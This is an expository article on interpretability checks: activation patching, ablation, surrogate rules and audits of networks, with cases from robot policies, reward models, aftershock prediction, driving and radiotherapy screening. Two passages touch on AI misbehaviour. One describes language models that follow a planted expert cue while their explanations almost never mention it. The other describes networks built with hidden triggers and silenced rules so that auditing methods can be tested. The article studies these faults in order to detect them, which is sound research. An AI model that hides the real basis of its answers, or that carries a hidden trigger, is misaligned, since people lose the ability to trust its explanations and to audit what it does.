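*Activation patching* tests for use directly. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and let the rest of the computation continue. If M is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer, then

share recovered = (M after patching − M of receiving run) / (M of donor run − M of receiving run)

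A share of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and a share of 1 means that the output followed them completely.

The toy alarm outputs 0.6 in a run with a smoke level of 0.7 and −1 in a run with a smoke level of 0.3. In the first run h1 is 0.4, and copying this value into the second run raises the output from −1 to 0.6. The share recovered is 1, so h1 carries the whole effect of smoke.

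Patching a single unit can also mislead. Two runs without smoke, at temperatures of 0.9 and 0.3, both output −1. Copying only h2 from the hot run into the cold one gives 2.7 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the alarm sounds, although no temperature could cause this. Copying h2 and h3 together leaves the output at −1. Before interpreting the effect of one component, it is worth checking that changing the whole input affects the output.

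Patching every layer and position separately takes one run each, which adds up to a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying the difference in activations by the gradient of M. The method relies on the output changing linearly with the activations. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with real patching and found a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. When they reversed direction words, the estimates for some layers of π0.5 were close to zero, even though patching those layers had strong effects. Anyone using attribution patching should check a sample of its estimates by real patching.

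#### Did the content matter, or just the disturbance?

Foreign activations can change an output simply because they are foreign. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes subtracting the effect of a matched control:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of a control without the content

One control for patching copies activations from a run with a different version of the input. Another uses a neutral input of the same length. If these controls change the output as much as the intended patch does, the result provides no evidence about the content.

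Eftekharizadeh tried this on a case where the cause was known. Multiple-choice questions came with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had picked a particular wrong option. The sentence made three language models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's claim.

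Comparing edits to a model's activations only with edits along a random direction can miss effects that don't depend on the claimed answer. In one model, a direction in the activations recovered the claimed answer with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Editing the activations along it had a larger effect than editing them along a random direction with matched geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction by the same procedure, so that it no longer represented the expert's choice. Edits along this new direction still reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

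The failed control doesn't prove that the explanation did not depend on the expert, because the information could have taken a route that the experiment did not alter. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the use of this information was "not established".

### When other parts compensate

Switching off a component, known as *ablation*, seems simpler than patching, but it can make an important component look unnecessary. Suppose component A passes on a signal s, which is never negative, and component B computes ReLU(s − A). Normally A carries the whole signal and B equals zero. With A switched off, B becomes s, so the sum A + B stays the same. Switching off B alone also leaves the sum unchanged, but ablating both would destroy the signal.

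Wulff and Cangelosi cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues that documented this kind of self-repair in language models. They suggest that self-repair may also explain why, in their own results, some late layers of both robot policies had effects in the opposite direction from the early ones, but they did not test this.

A network can also hold information in several places. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, and searched for features that correspond to recognisable concepts. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried. They take this to suggest that each concept is spread over several features. An auditor who tested the features one at a time could wrongly conclude that the policy ignored the concept.

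Ablation can also overstate a layer's importance. Setting any single layer of the X-VLA policy to zero reduced the policy's success rate to zero. This shows that later layers depend on something close to their usual input, but not which information in it matters. Replacing activations with those from another real run avoids some of this disruption. Ablating several candidate components together helps to reveal any that compensate when others are removed.

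### Where a cultural cue settles an answer

*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial advice, shows what patching can add to behavioural tests. The researchers gave twelve language models 304 questions whose correct answer differs between Islamic and conventional Western finance. Each question also had one wrong answer for each system. The researchers then added a short cue about the user, such as a name, a city or a request for an option that complies with Islamic law.

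That request was the strongest cue, raising the share of Islamic answers by an average of 66 percentage points. Saying that the user worked at an Islamic bank raised it by 62 points, but a cue about an institutional role within Islamic finance, which didn't use the word "Islamic", lowered it by about 2. Mentioning Ramadan or charitable giving had an effect of about 30 points, so this doesn't look like a detector for the word "Islamic" alone, though the other three results would fit one.

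To find where the cues took effect, Elbadry and colleagues tested eight models with public weights on five families of cues, for 40 combinations. They used questions where a model gave the correct Western answer without the cue and a wrong Islamic answer with it. They copied the residual stream from the run without the cue into the run with it, one layer at a time.

In all 40 combinations, copying had no effect before a certain depth, but at or after that depth it restored the Western answer for 59 to 100% of the questions. The depth ranged from 55 to 84% of the way through the network. The earliest was in Llama-3.1-8B, at around layer 18 of 32.

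If researchers copy the entire state of the answer position after the last layer, they restore the answer because they have copied the answer itself. The depth at which copying starts to work is more informative. Before that depth, later layers can still bring the cue's influence back from other positions, and after it, the answer is largely settled.

The five cues could take hold at almost the same depth within a model, with a spread as small as 0.02. Elbadry and colleagues infer that the depth depends on the model rather than the cue. They also report that one cue's depth varied by up to 0.42 between models, which is impossible if all 40 depths lie between 0.55 and 0.84, a range of 0.29. One of the figures must be wrong or measured differently, but the conclusion that models differ holds in either case.

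The researchers also estimated which answer each layer favoured by converting its activations directly into answer probabilities, a method called the logit lens. In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, a Muslim name shifted the probabilities towards the Islamic answers more than the explicit request did, but its influence then mostly disappeared. Someone probing those early layers might well have concluded that the name mattered most. Elbadry and colleagues treat the logit-lens results as descriptive and base their causal claims only on patching.

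### Images that a model may not need

Vision-language models take an image and a question about it. A model that always outputs "yellow" for questions about the colour of a banana will usually be right without using the image. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image.

A common check is to remove the images and compare the scores, but the difference in scores can be smaller than the share of answers that changed, as it can when testers shuffle an input. If a model gets 60% of questions right with images and 45% without, anywhere from 15% to 95% of its answers may have changed.

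Swapping the image is a better test than removing it, for the same reasons as in the resampling tests above. If the model still answers "yellow" when shown a photograph of a green banana, it relied on the wording of the question or on what bananas usually look like. Researchers could then patch activations from the image positions to find out whether the colour information never reached the answer position or reached it but was outweighed by the familiar answer.

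Robot policies built on these models can depend more on one input image than on another. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blacked out the cameras of several policies. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero. With only the external camera black and the robot's wrist camera still working, three policies succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their attempts. These behavioural results mean that the policies need images but can often manage without the external view.

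### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

The same policies were much less sensitive to language. Fei and colleagues tested ten of them on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change they tried. So they removed the instructions entirely. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on the object suite of tasks and got much worse only on the suite of long tasks.

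They also changed the target, for example by replacing "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in both the instruction and the definition of success, while both items were in the scene. The success rate fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the policies still tended to go for the original object.

Swapping the target gives stronger evidence of neglect than blanking the instruction because it tests whether the policy obeys a different instruction. A policy can succeed without an instruction when the scene makes the task obvious, but it might still follow a new instruction if given one.

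Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions, which goes further than their results support. OpenVLA, an older policy, fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when they reworded its instructions, and a policy that ignored language could not have dropped that far.

#### The answer depends on the scene

Grant and colleagues ran the blank-instruction test on more recent policies too. These are some of their success rates, with the normal instruction first and a blank one second:

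| Policy | Object suite | Spatial suite | Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 91% → 55% | 93% → 6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | – | 97% → 0% |

The goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy without an instruction can do little better than guess and should succeed about 10% of the time. The measured success rates range from 0 to 12%. In the object suite, a policy can infer more about the task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT therefore comes close to ignoring the instruction in the object suite, but not in the goal suite.

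These figures conflict with those of Fei and colleagues, who found a clear drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on long tasks. The two groups may have used different versions of the policy or blanked the instruction differently. A third result, from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), agrees better with Grant and colleagues. When a modified version of the policy π0 received a generic command such as "do something" in place of every instruction, it succeeded on 96.2% of attempts in the object suite but 5.4% in the goal suite.

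SmolVLA, a smaller policy, failed all 500 attempts on the object suite with a blank instruction. It also failed all 12 attempts in a test with empty, one-token and irrelevant text, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right instruction. It may have needed the information in the instruction, or the unfamiliar text may have disrupted it, since a blank instruction is unlike anything in the training data.

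#### What the activations add

Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task, then injected them while it faced a different scene and instruction. This extends activation patching from a single step to a whole episode. In 99.6% of the comparisons for π0.5, excluding steps where the difference was too small to judge, the movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one. The policy completed the new task only 2.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

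They repeated the experiment on a real robot arm. When they moved the original object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during recording and injected the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, whether or not anything was there. Without the injection, it went to the object's new position. The injected activations therefore specified a location rather than an object to find.

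Other policies were harder to redirect, with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 on the same measure. In four of the five policies, editing the activations at the instruction's positions restored the choice of goal when the instruction was blank. Language can therefore affect the action, but the scene often determines it first.

Wulff and Cangelosi support this milder reading. They altered the instructions at 10,000 steps taken from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and measured the effects of patching. Synonyms and objects missing from the scene made comparatively little difference to either policy, while blank instructions and reversed directions had strong effects. But they scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so their results show that changing the instruction changes the movement; they don't show whether the robot would move in the newly requested direction.

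#### Why it happens, and attempts to fix it

In most training scenes, a policy can predict the right action from the picture, so it gains little from the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy with the instruction hidden, and it succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with the instruction. Like the partial-input tests described earlier, this shows that the data permit a shortcut. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of training sets that found fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique.

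Researchers have proposed changes to training and data. LangForce tries to separate what the image alone predicts from what the instruction adds. Fei and colleagues trained a policy further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate on reworded instructions from 81.0% to 85.8%. That gain is hard to interpret, because a policy that ignored the wording altogether would also do well on this test. A convincing fix should make the robot pick up the tomato sauce when told to, even with the soup beside it.

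### Reward models and the missing prompt

A reward model gives a score to a language model's response, and developers use the scores to train other models or select data. The score r(x, y) is meant to measure how well response y answers prompt x. One way to check how much the prompt matters is to split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = g(y) + h(x, y)

Here g(y) is the response's average score over randomly chosen prompts, and h(x, y) is the amount the actual prompt adds or subtracts. If h is always zero, the score doesn't depend on the prompt. When prompts and responses are paired at random, the prompt's total influence, as defined for the toy alarm, is the variance of h divided by the variance of r.

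The usual training method can produce a model that ignores the prompt. It shows the model two responses to the same prompt and rewards it for scoring the preferred one higher. Both responses were written for that prompt, so both are usually on topic, and training does little to teach the model to check relevance. If people tend to prefer the longer or more polite response, the model can rank many pairs correctly from length and tone alone.

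Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that pairwise training also leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt undetermined. If two responses to a prompt score 3 and 1, adding 10 to both scores doesn't change which response is preferred. This is a different fault from ignoring the prompt, because the added amount depends only on the prompt. It matters when developers compare responses to different prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones.

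Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that were matched except for what they learned about ratings. Some learned the correct average rating for each prompt's responses as well as the differences between responses, and others learned only the differences. They then used the models to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. For the larger models, learning the averages improved the selected responses by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. But the models trained without averages were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%, so a standard benchmark would have given a higher score to the models that were worse at this selection task.

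This experiment doesn't show by itself whether a model neglects the prompt, since the model could partly predict the average from the responses themselves. The *Poolwise* protocol includes a more direct test, which keeps each response fixed and rescores it under wrong prompts, a generic instruction and three paraphrases of the original prompt. A model that uses the prompt properly should give a lower score when the prompt is wrong and nearly the same score for a paraphrase.

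Pairing responses with the wrong prompts is an easy test, because most of the responses are then plainly off topic. *RMGAP* (2026) tests finer distinctions, using four responses in different styles and a prompt written to suit each one. In an example about defining armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suits a short, formal response, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop suits a long, casual one.

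A reward model that ignored the prompt would score the same response highest all four times, so it would pick the right response once in four. If the test compared responses in pairs, the model would be right half the time. Three models from the Skywork family averaged between 64.7 and 70.0 out of 100, well above both figures. They evidently used the prompt, but they often picked a response in the wrong style for it.

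All this evidence is behavioural. Patching could show whether the prompt's content fails to reach the score or reaches it but has too little effect, which would help in choosing a remedy. Some researchers are trying to strengthen the link between prompt and score during training. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains an additional model, a prompt decoder, and uses its scores in training the reward model. To check that the decoder responds to substance, it compares preferred responses with versions that keep the facts but change the style. The decoder took less than an hour to train on one consumer graphics card, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle.

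## Showing that a simple rule reproduces the network

A network that ignores most of its input may still use the rest in a complicated way. Knowing that the toy alarm depends only on smoke doesn't tell us whether it sounds above some smoke level, within some range of levels or in a more complicated pattern. To call a network a narrow detector, someone has to write down the rule and show that it gives the same answers as the network.

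A simpler model or program that is meant to reproduce a network's outputs is called a *surrogate*. It has two scores that are easy to confuse:

fidelity = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ]

accuracy = Pr[ g(x) = y ]

Here f(x) is the network's output, g(x) is the surrogate's output, and y is the right answer. Only fidelity measures whether the surrogate reproduces what the network does, including its mistakes.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If a network and a rule each get 90% of yes/no questions right, they can disagree on anywhere from none of the questions, when they make the same mistakes, to 20%, when their mistakes never overlap. At 70% accuracy each, they could disagree on as many as 60%.

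A difference in accuracy is more informative because it sets a minimum on how many answers differ. Goworek and colleagues report that a small trained network recognised 96.7% of handwritten digits, while a rule that compares each image with the average image of each digit recognised 82.0%. The two must disagree on at least 14.7% of the images, so the network does not compute that rule.

### The procedure

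1. Write the rule in full, including every threshold and the range of inputs it covers.
2. Run the rule and the network on fresh inputs that played no part in devising the rule, and count how often their outputs match.
3. Search for inputs on which the two differ.
4. Collect more inputs of that kind and report the agreement on them separately.

None of these steps uses the right answers, so the procedure works on unlabelled data, and mistakes in the labels can't affect it.

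The rule should also specify which output it reproduces. For the toy alarm, "8x1 − 5 is positive" gives the right decision at every smoke level. As a formula for the output itself, 8x1 − 5 is exact only when x1 is at least 0.5. With no smoke it gives −5, while the alarm's real output is −1. For numerical outputs, the usual measure of fidelity is the share of the network's variance that the surrogate explains:

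1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f)

### When 99% agreement is empty

Suppose two engineers examine an alarm whose weights they can't read. One thinks it responds only to smoke, and the other thinks it also sounds in hot rooms without smoke. They have 10,000 readings, including 100 from hot, smoke-free rooms. The alarm sounds in all 100.

| Candidate rule | Matches on 9,900 other readings | Matches on 100 hot, smoke-free readings | Overall agreement |
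|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke only | 9,900 | 0 | 99.00% |
| Smoke or heat, with a slightly wrong smoke threshold | 9,801 | 100 | 99.01% |

The smoke-only rule is wrong in every case that the engineers disagree about, yet its overall score is only 0.01 points lower. A smaller test of 100 random readings would have a 37% chance of containing no hot, smoke-free room, and the smoke-only rule would then score 100%.

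Taking more random readings is inefficient, because 99% of them don't bear on the question. It is better to test the alarm only in hot rooms without smoke. As in resampling, 300 tests in which the alarm stays silent would be enough to put its rate of sounding in such rooms below 1% with 95% confidence. In this example, the first test would refute the smoke-only rule.

### Searching for disagreements

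The best inputs to test depend on the rule. For a rule with a threshold, they are the values just above and below it. For example, the rule "smoke above 0.6" for the toy alarm is wrong between 0.6 and 0.625. That range covers 2.5% of evenly spread readings, but such readings may be very rare in the records of a quiet building. Stepping through smoke levels from 0.59 to 0.64 reveals the error at once.

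If two cues always appear together in the data, as smoke and heat might, the test needs to separate them. A smoke rule and a heat rule give different answers on a reading with a lot of smoke and no heat, so the network's output can match only one of them.

For a network with continuous inputs, one way to search for disagreements with the rule is to change an input step by step to increase |f(x) − g(x)|. The search often stops at a small difference when there is a larger one elsewhere, so it helps to try several starting points. It can also end at an input that never occurs in practice, which counts against the rule only if that input is within the range of inputs the rule is stated to cover.

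If the rule can be written as a small ReLU network, a verifier can do the search exhaustively. The method described earlier compared two copies of one network. Here, the rule replaces one copy, both receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether |f(x) − g(x)| can exceed δ anywhere in the range. A proof that it can't is much stronger than any agreement score, but often takes too much computation to obtain.

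When the rule's output differs from the network's, the investigator can add an exception to the rule and test it again on new inputs. Each exception makes the rule longer, and with enough of them it becomes a list of the network's outputs, so it helps to limit the rule's length before testing begins.

### A Breakout network that ignores the bricks

The clearest example of a short program reproducing a whole network comes from November 2026 work on weight-space programming, in which language models read, write or edit a network's weights directly as numbers. MIT researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to identify trained networks and to write one that plays Breakout. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights and biases in a single reply, without running any code.

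The network has 600 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and six outputs, one for each possible action. Only 815 of its parameters, about 4%, are non-zero, and it uses six of the 32 units in the first hidden layer. The weights into the second hidden layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so the units there act almost like on/off switches.

Goworek and colleagues suspected that Astra had planned a strategy and then translated it into weights, so they tried to reverse the translation. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra the weights, the architecture and the game's rules and source code, and asked each to write a Python program equivalent to the network. Both were allowed to analyse the weights in Python, but not to run the network or any of its layers, or to simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

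Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, they also had the same average score as the network, 502.9. Their explanations matched each other and the design that Astra had described when writing the network:

- Two first-layer units track which way the ball is moving.
- Four more predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls.
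- The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

Neither model showed any connection from the bricks to the output, which is the strictest sense in which a network can ignore an input. The game is about breaking bricks, but the ball will hit them without being aimed as long as the paddle keeps returning it.

Perfect agreement on the 49,189 states would put the rate of disagreement below about 0.006% with 95% confidence if the states were independent draws. States from the same game are not independent, so the test alone supports a weaker claim. But the programs were derived from the weights rather than from a sample of the network's moves, so they could not have been fitted to the test states.

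When Goworek and colleagues told the models nothing about the game, both still wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation. They did this without the game's source code, which might have helped them guess the strategy. Both worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. The models were told not to run the network, but nothing prevented them from doing so. Another agent later checked the runs and found no violations.

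#### Copying the mistakes too

The same two models decompiled three other written networks, which had average scores of 336, 14 and 1. Again, the programs matched their networks in every tested state. The last program is nearly useless at playing Breakout, so someone judging it by its game score would have rejected the correct explanation of the network.

Astra's programs matched its network even on boards that cannot occur in a game, because the large weights always turn the deciding units fully on or off. Simple rules reproduced Opus 5.5's network exactly only on boards that can occur in a game. That network uses weights of ±3 at the corresponding point, and on other boards some of its units can take values between on and off.

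#### Written and trained networks

Astra wrote this network, and no training was involved. The trained Breakout network mentioned earlier has far more non-zero weights, and they are much smaller, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Its first-layer map still shows where the paddle moves, but there may be no short program behind such a network. Language models had written all the networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled.

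A trained network with 20,000 non-zero weights could still follow a short rule closely, because many small weights may cancel or have too little effect to change the decision. But deriving the rule from the weights is then much harder, and the result will usually be approximate, so the investigator must measure how closely it matches the network and search for exceptions.

Some tasks may have no short rule. Handwritten digits vary too much for a few simple conditions, and Astra's attempts to write digit classifiers reached only 49.6% on average. Breakout is an unusually favourable case because its grid consists of zeros and ones and its ball moves predictably.

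### Predicting aftershocks with one neuron

Comparing accuracy instead can go wrong, as a dispute about predicting aftershocks shows. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur. For each small region around an earthquake, the network received a description of how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock and estimated the probability of at least one aftershock there.

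Its AUC, the ranking measure also used for the skin-cancer networks, was 0.849. Coulomb failure stress change, the standard measure seismologists use, scored 0.583, not much better than chance.

The network had six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 parameters. In the preprint of a comment that *Nature* later published, Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed that a model with two parameters did as well. Change in stress has six independent components. They added up the absolute values of these, took the logarithm and fed it into a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single unit:

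Pr(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β0 + β1 · log10 S)))

Here S is the sum, and β0 and β1 are the two parameters. The AUC was 0.85. The two models also had the same precision, 5.4%, so about one in 19 of the regions they marked as likely to have an aftershock had one.

Mignan and Broccardo then replaced stress with two quantities that seismologists can measure more directly: the distance r from the fault rupture and the average slip d along it, both in metres. This model has three parameters:

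Pr(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10.18 − 2.32 · log10 r + 1.16 · log10 d)))

With a slip of 1 metre, the model gives 71% at a distance of 10 km and 19% at 100 km. These are not real frequencies, because the training data contained equal numbers of regions with and without aftershocks. But the model scored 0.86 at ranking regions, slightly better than the deep network.

#### What equal scores leave open

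These results are good evidence that the task, as DeVries and colleagues set it up, doesn't need a deep network. They don't show that the network computes either formula. AUC measures only how well a model ranks regions with aftershocks above regions without them, so two models can both reach 0.85 while making different mistakes.

*Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, a later review by Mignan and Broccardo (2019), maps the three models' predictions for three earthquakes. The deep network and the one-unit stress model produced similar maps. The distance model was the most accurate of the three, but its maps were simpler and blurrier than those of the other two.

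The maps are a rough check of fidelity, but the original paper's abstract already contained a better one. DeVries and colleagues reported that three simple stress measures each explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. This figure measures fidelity because the comparison was with the network's predictions rather than the aftershocks. The three measures were the sum of absolute values that Mignan and Broccardo later used, the maximum change in shear stress, and the von Mises criterion, which engineers use to predict when a material will give way.

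The network was therefore close to a narrow detector on that data, but we can't tell from the variance explained which rule it follows. If "variance explained" means the squared correlation, any two of the three measures must have a correlation of at least 0.96, so the data hardly distinguish them. The network's inputs are better evidence of the rule. DeVries and colleagues gave the network only the absolute value of each stress component and the negative of that value, so it never received the components' signs.

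If neither has shear components, a stress change with values of 1, 1 and 0 along the three axes gives the network the same inputs as one with values of 1, −1 and 0. The network must therefore give the same output for both. But the maximum shear stress is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, and the von Mises measure is 1 for the first and about 1.73 for the second, so the network can't be computing either measure exactly. It could still be computing the sum of absolute values, which is 2 in both cases.

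Even for the sum, the remaining variance of up to 2% needs checking. It could come from small errors everywhere or large errors in a few unusual regions. Searching for the largest disagreements between the rule and the network would show which.

(Because the network receives every value twice, once with its sign reversed, anyone comparing its column norms should first subtract one column of each pair from the other.)

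#### The replies

Brendan Meade, the senior author of the original paper, replied to the *Nature* comment that a simpler model's ability to closely approximate the network was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). The 98% figure supports him. But Mignan and Broccardo pointed out that the same team had obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from these simple measures in 2017. If so, the network was not needed to find the measures, and the large improvement over Coulomb stress came from the choice of measure.

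*Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) uses Occam's razor to argue that, since the large and small models perform alike, the simplest is likely to be correct. This is a reasonable argument about earthquakes but a poor one about networks, because training doesn't have to find the simplest function that fits the data.

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, raised a separate objection. He suspected that information had leaked between the training and test sets. His rerun, described in *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, produced higher scores on the test set than on the training set, which is unusual. It also produced similar results with 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million. Synced reports that DeVries and Meade answered that his concerns had no scientific basis and that their aim had been insight into aftershocks. A leak could make the AUC too high, but it would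 not invalidate a comparison of the network's outputs with a formula's on the same inputs.

### Two driving networks with the same agreement

Fidelity can also miss differences between networks, since two networks can agree equally well with a third while using different parts of the input. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a case in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They took two copies of a network that estimates a steering angle from a camera image and trained them further on images with a patch added in the top left, covering 4.9% of the frame.

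For one copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering angle and the road in the image was unrelated to that angle, so this copy learned to use the patch. For the other copy, the patch carried no information, so the network had to keep using the road.

Safaei and colleagues checked that the training had worked. The outputs of the copy that read the patch correlated at 0.99 with the angle encoded there. When they kept the patch fixed and changed the road, that copy's outputs had a standard deviation of only 0.011. The outputs of the copy that read the road correlated at 0.92 with those of the original network.

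They then took 60 new frames and set the patch in each to encode the original network's prediction. One copy could now match the original by using the patch, and the other by using the road. On a scale where 1 means identical steering, each copy's agreement with the original was 0.66, so a tester could not tell from these scores alone which copy was ignoring the road.

A score of 0.66 is far from a perfect match. If the study used the same formula here as for its other steering comparisons, the score means the steering values typically differ by about 0.08, close to the change of 0.1 that the researchers used to probe the networks. The result shows that different mechanisms can produce equal agreement, but not that a copy reading the patch could match the original almost exactly on a large set of images.

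#### Finding the patch

To see what each copy relied on, Safaei and colleagues searched for a small change to the image that would shift the predicted steering value by about 0.1, and mapped where the change fell. If the change were spread evenly, 4.9% of it would fall on the patch. The actual share was 3.5 times that for the copy that read the patch, 0.9 times for the original network, and 0.7 times for the copy that read the road.

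The maps also separated the copies by their distance from the original's map, which was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch. But even for a network that hardly responded to the road, only about 17% of the change (3.5 times 4.9%) fell inside the patch. Someone who saw only that map might still have concluded that the network used most of the scene.

The method has other limits. The patch was in a corner that the road mostly avoids, which made the maps easier to tell apart, and Safaei and colleagues have not yet tried a patch that overlaps the road. A similar experiment with networks that mark lanes and drivable areas did not work. Safaei and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one based on gradients, using pairs of real and synthetic images. For the steering network, the two methods' estimates of how far the evidence had shifted correlated at only 0.13.

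A more direct test makes the patch and the road conflict. On the 60 frames, "steer by the patch" and "steer by the road" predict nearly the same angles, so a copy's agreement with either rule can't show which one it follows. If a tester swaps the patches between a left turn and a right turn, the two rules predict opposite directions, and each copy should follow the cue it learned. The tester has to suspect the patch before trying this, and even a rough map can help them notice it.

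## How well the checks find known flaws

Safaei and colleagues trained one of their two driving networks to ignore the road, so they knew which one had the flaw. Researchers don't know the right diagnosis for an ordinary network in advance, so they can't measure how often a check gets it right. In known-answer testing, they instead build networks with faults they have chosen, then see which methods find them.

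A *planted flaw* is a fault that researchers put into a network on purpose through its training data. A fair test needs a few other things as well:

- Researchers have to confirm that each flaw took hold, because training may not produce the fault they intended.
- The set has to include healthy networks. Otherwise a method that reported a fault every time would get a perfect score.
- Someone should attempt the diagnosis without seeing the network at all, to measure how far guessing goes.
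- The scoring rules have to exist before anyone reads the answers, and each claim needs testing on fresh inputs.

### A silenced rule

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, ran a test of this kind on networks that screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Each network receives eight numbers describing a request. It either passes the request to automated planning software or escalates it to a physicist, which it should do if at least one of four rules applies:

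| Rule | Escalate when |
|---|---|
| Cap | the dose requested for the target region is higher than the maximum allowed anywhere in it |
| Jaw | more than 0.1 cc of jawbone must receive the requested dose, and that dose is above the jaw's limit |
| Cord | the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows |
| Missing structure | the request names a structure that nobody has outlined on the scan |

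The jaw rule takes some working out. At most 5% of the target may receive less than the requested dose, so

jaw volume that must receive the dose = jaw volume inside the target − 0.05 × target volume.

For example, if a target of 150 cc contains 15.3 cc of jaw, at least 15.3 − 7.5 = 7.8 cc of jaw must receive the full dose. If the jaw's limit is 53.1 gray (the unit of radiation dose), a request for 66.5 gray cannot be met.

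To make a network ignore a rule, Nusrat and Nusrat introduced a *confound*, a pattern in the training data in which one cue always accompanies another. For instance, every training request that broke the jaw rule also broke the cap rule. A network could get all of these requests right by checking only the cap, and a test on similar data would show no errors. The networks trained with this confound failed on every new request that broke only the jaw rule. The flaw was weaker for the missing-structure rule, where the failure rate was 54 to 68%.

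The main set had 21 networks, each with 433 parameters (weights and biases). Twelve had a silenced rule, three for each of the four rules. Another three had learned a cord threshold that was off by 3 gray. Three had a *hidden trigger*, a rare input condition that changes a network's behavior. The trigger was a target volume between 212 and 216 cc, which made the network overlook a missing structure. The last three were healthy. Nusrat and Nusrat also silenced the jaw rule in four earlier networks and in four larger ones with up to 4,801 parameters, bringing the number of networks with a silenced rule to 20.

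#### Two calculations on the weights

The first check used each input's column norm, which measures the overall size of the first-layer weights leaving that input. For each rule, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the norms of the inputs specific to it, then picked the rule with the smallest average. This was the silenced rule in all 20 networks, while random guessing would pick the silenced rule in about five.

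That score is impressive for a few lines of code, but the calculation always picks one of the four rules, even in a healthy network, so it can show which rule is weakest but not whether anything is wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat also already knew they had silenced a rule when they chose the calculation.

The column-norm check found none of the three shifted thresholds. A network with a shifted threshold still uses both cord inputs, so the norms of their columns stay large. The check also found none of the three triggers, because they depend on the target volume and the missing-structure flag, which a healthy network needs too.

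Finding the shifted threshold took a different calculation. Some first-layer units compare the cord's limit with the lowest dose that the anatomy allows, called the cord floor. The network receives each dose as (dose − 50)/10, so a unit with weights w and −w on these inputs and a bias of b receives the sum

w · (floor − limit)/10 + b.

This becomes positive when the floor exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w gray. For example, a unit with w = 2 and b = −0.5 switches on at a gap of 2.5 gray. In the three networks with the shifted threshold, the first such unit to switch on did so at a gap of 2.5 to 2.7 gray. In all the other networks that had such a unit, the gap was 0.03 gray or less. The calculation separated the two groups perfectly, but again Nusrat and Nusrat designed it after they knew what to look for.

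### Language models as auditors

Using a different calculation for each fault works only if someone has guessed the kind of fault. Weight-space programming might remove the need to guess, since a general-purpose language model could read the weights and choose its own checks. In the post that introduced the idea, Takehi and colleagues also used it to repair a network that had failed every attempt to drive a simulated car. GPT-6 Astra fixed the network by changing 6,073 of its 171,664 weights.

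Nusrat and Nusrat turned this into an audit. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the four rules in plain language and a network's weights as text. The model had no data and could not run code. It had to decide whether the network followed the rules, describe any requests on which the network didn't, and propose the smallest set of changes that would correct the network. A script then tested every claim and edit on about 420,000 requests.

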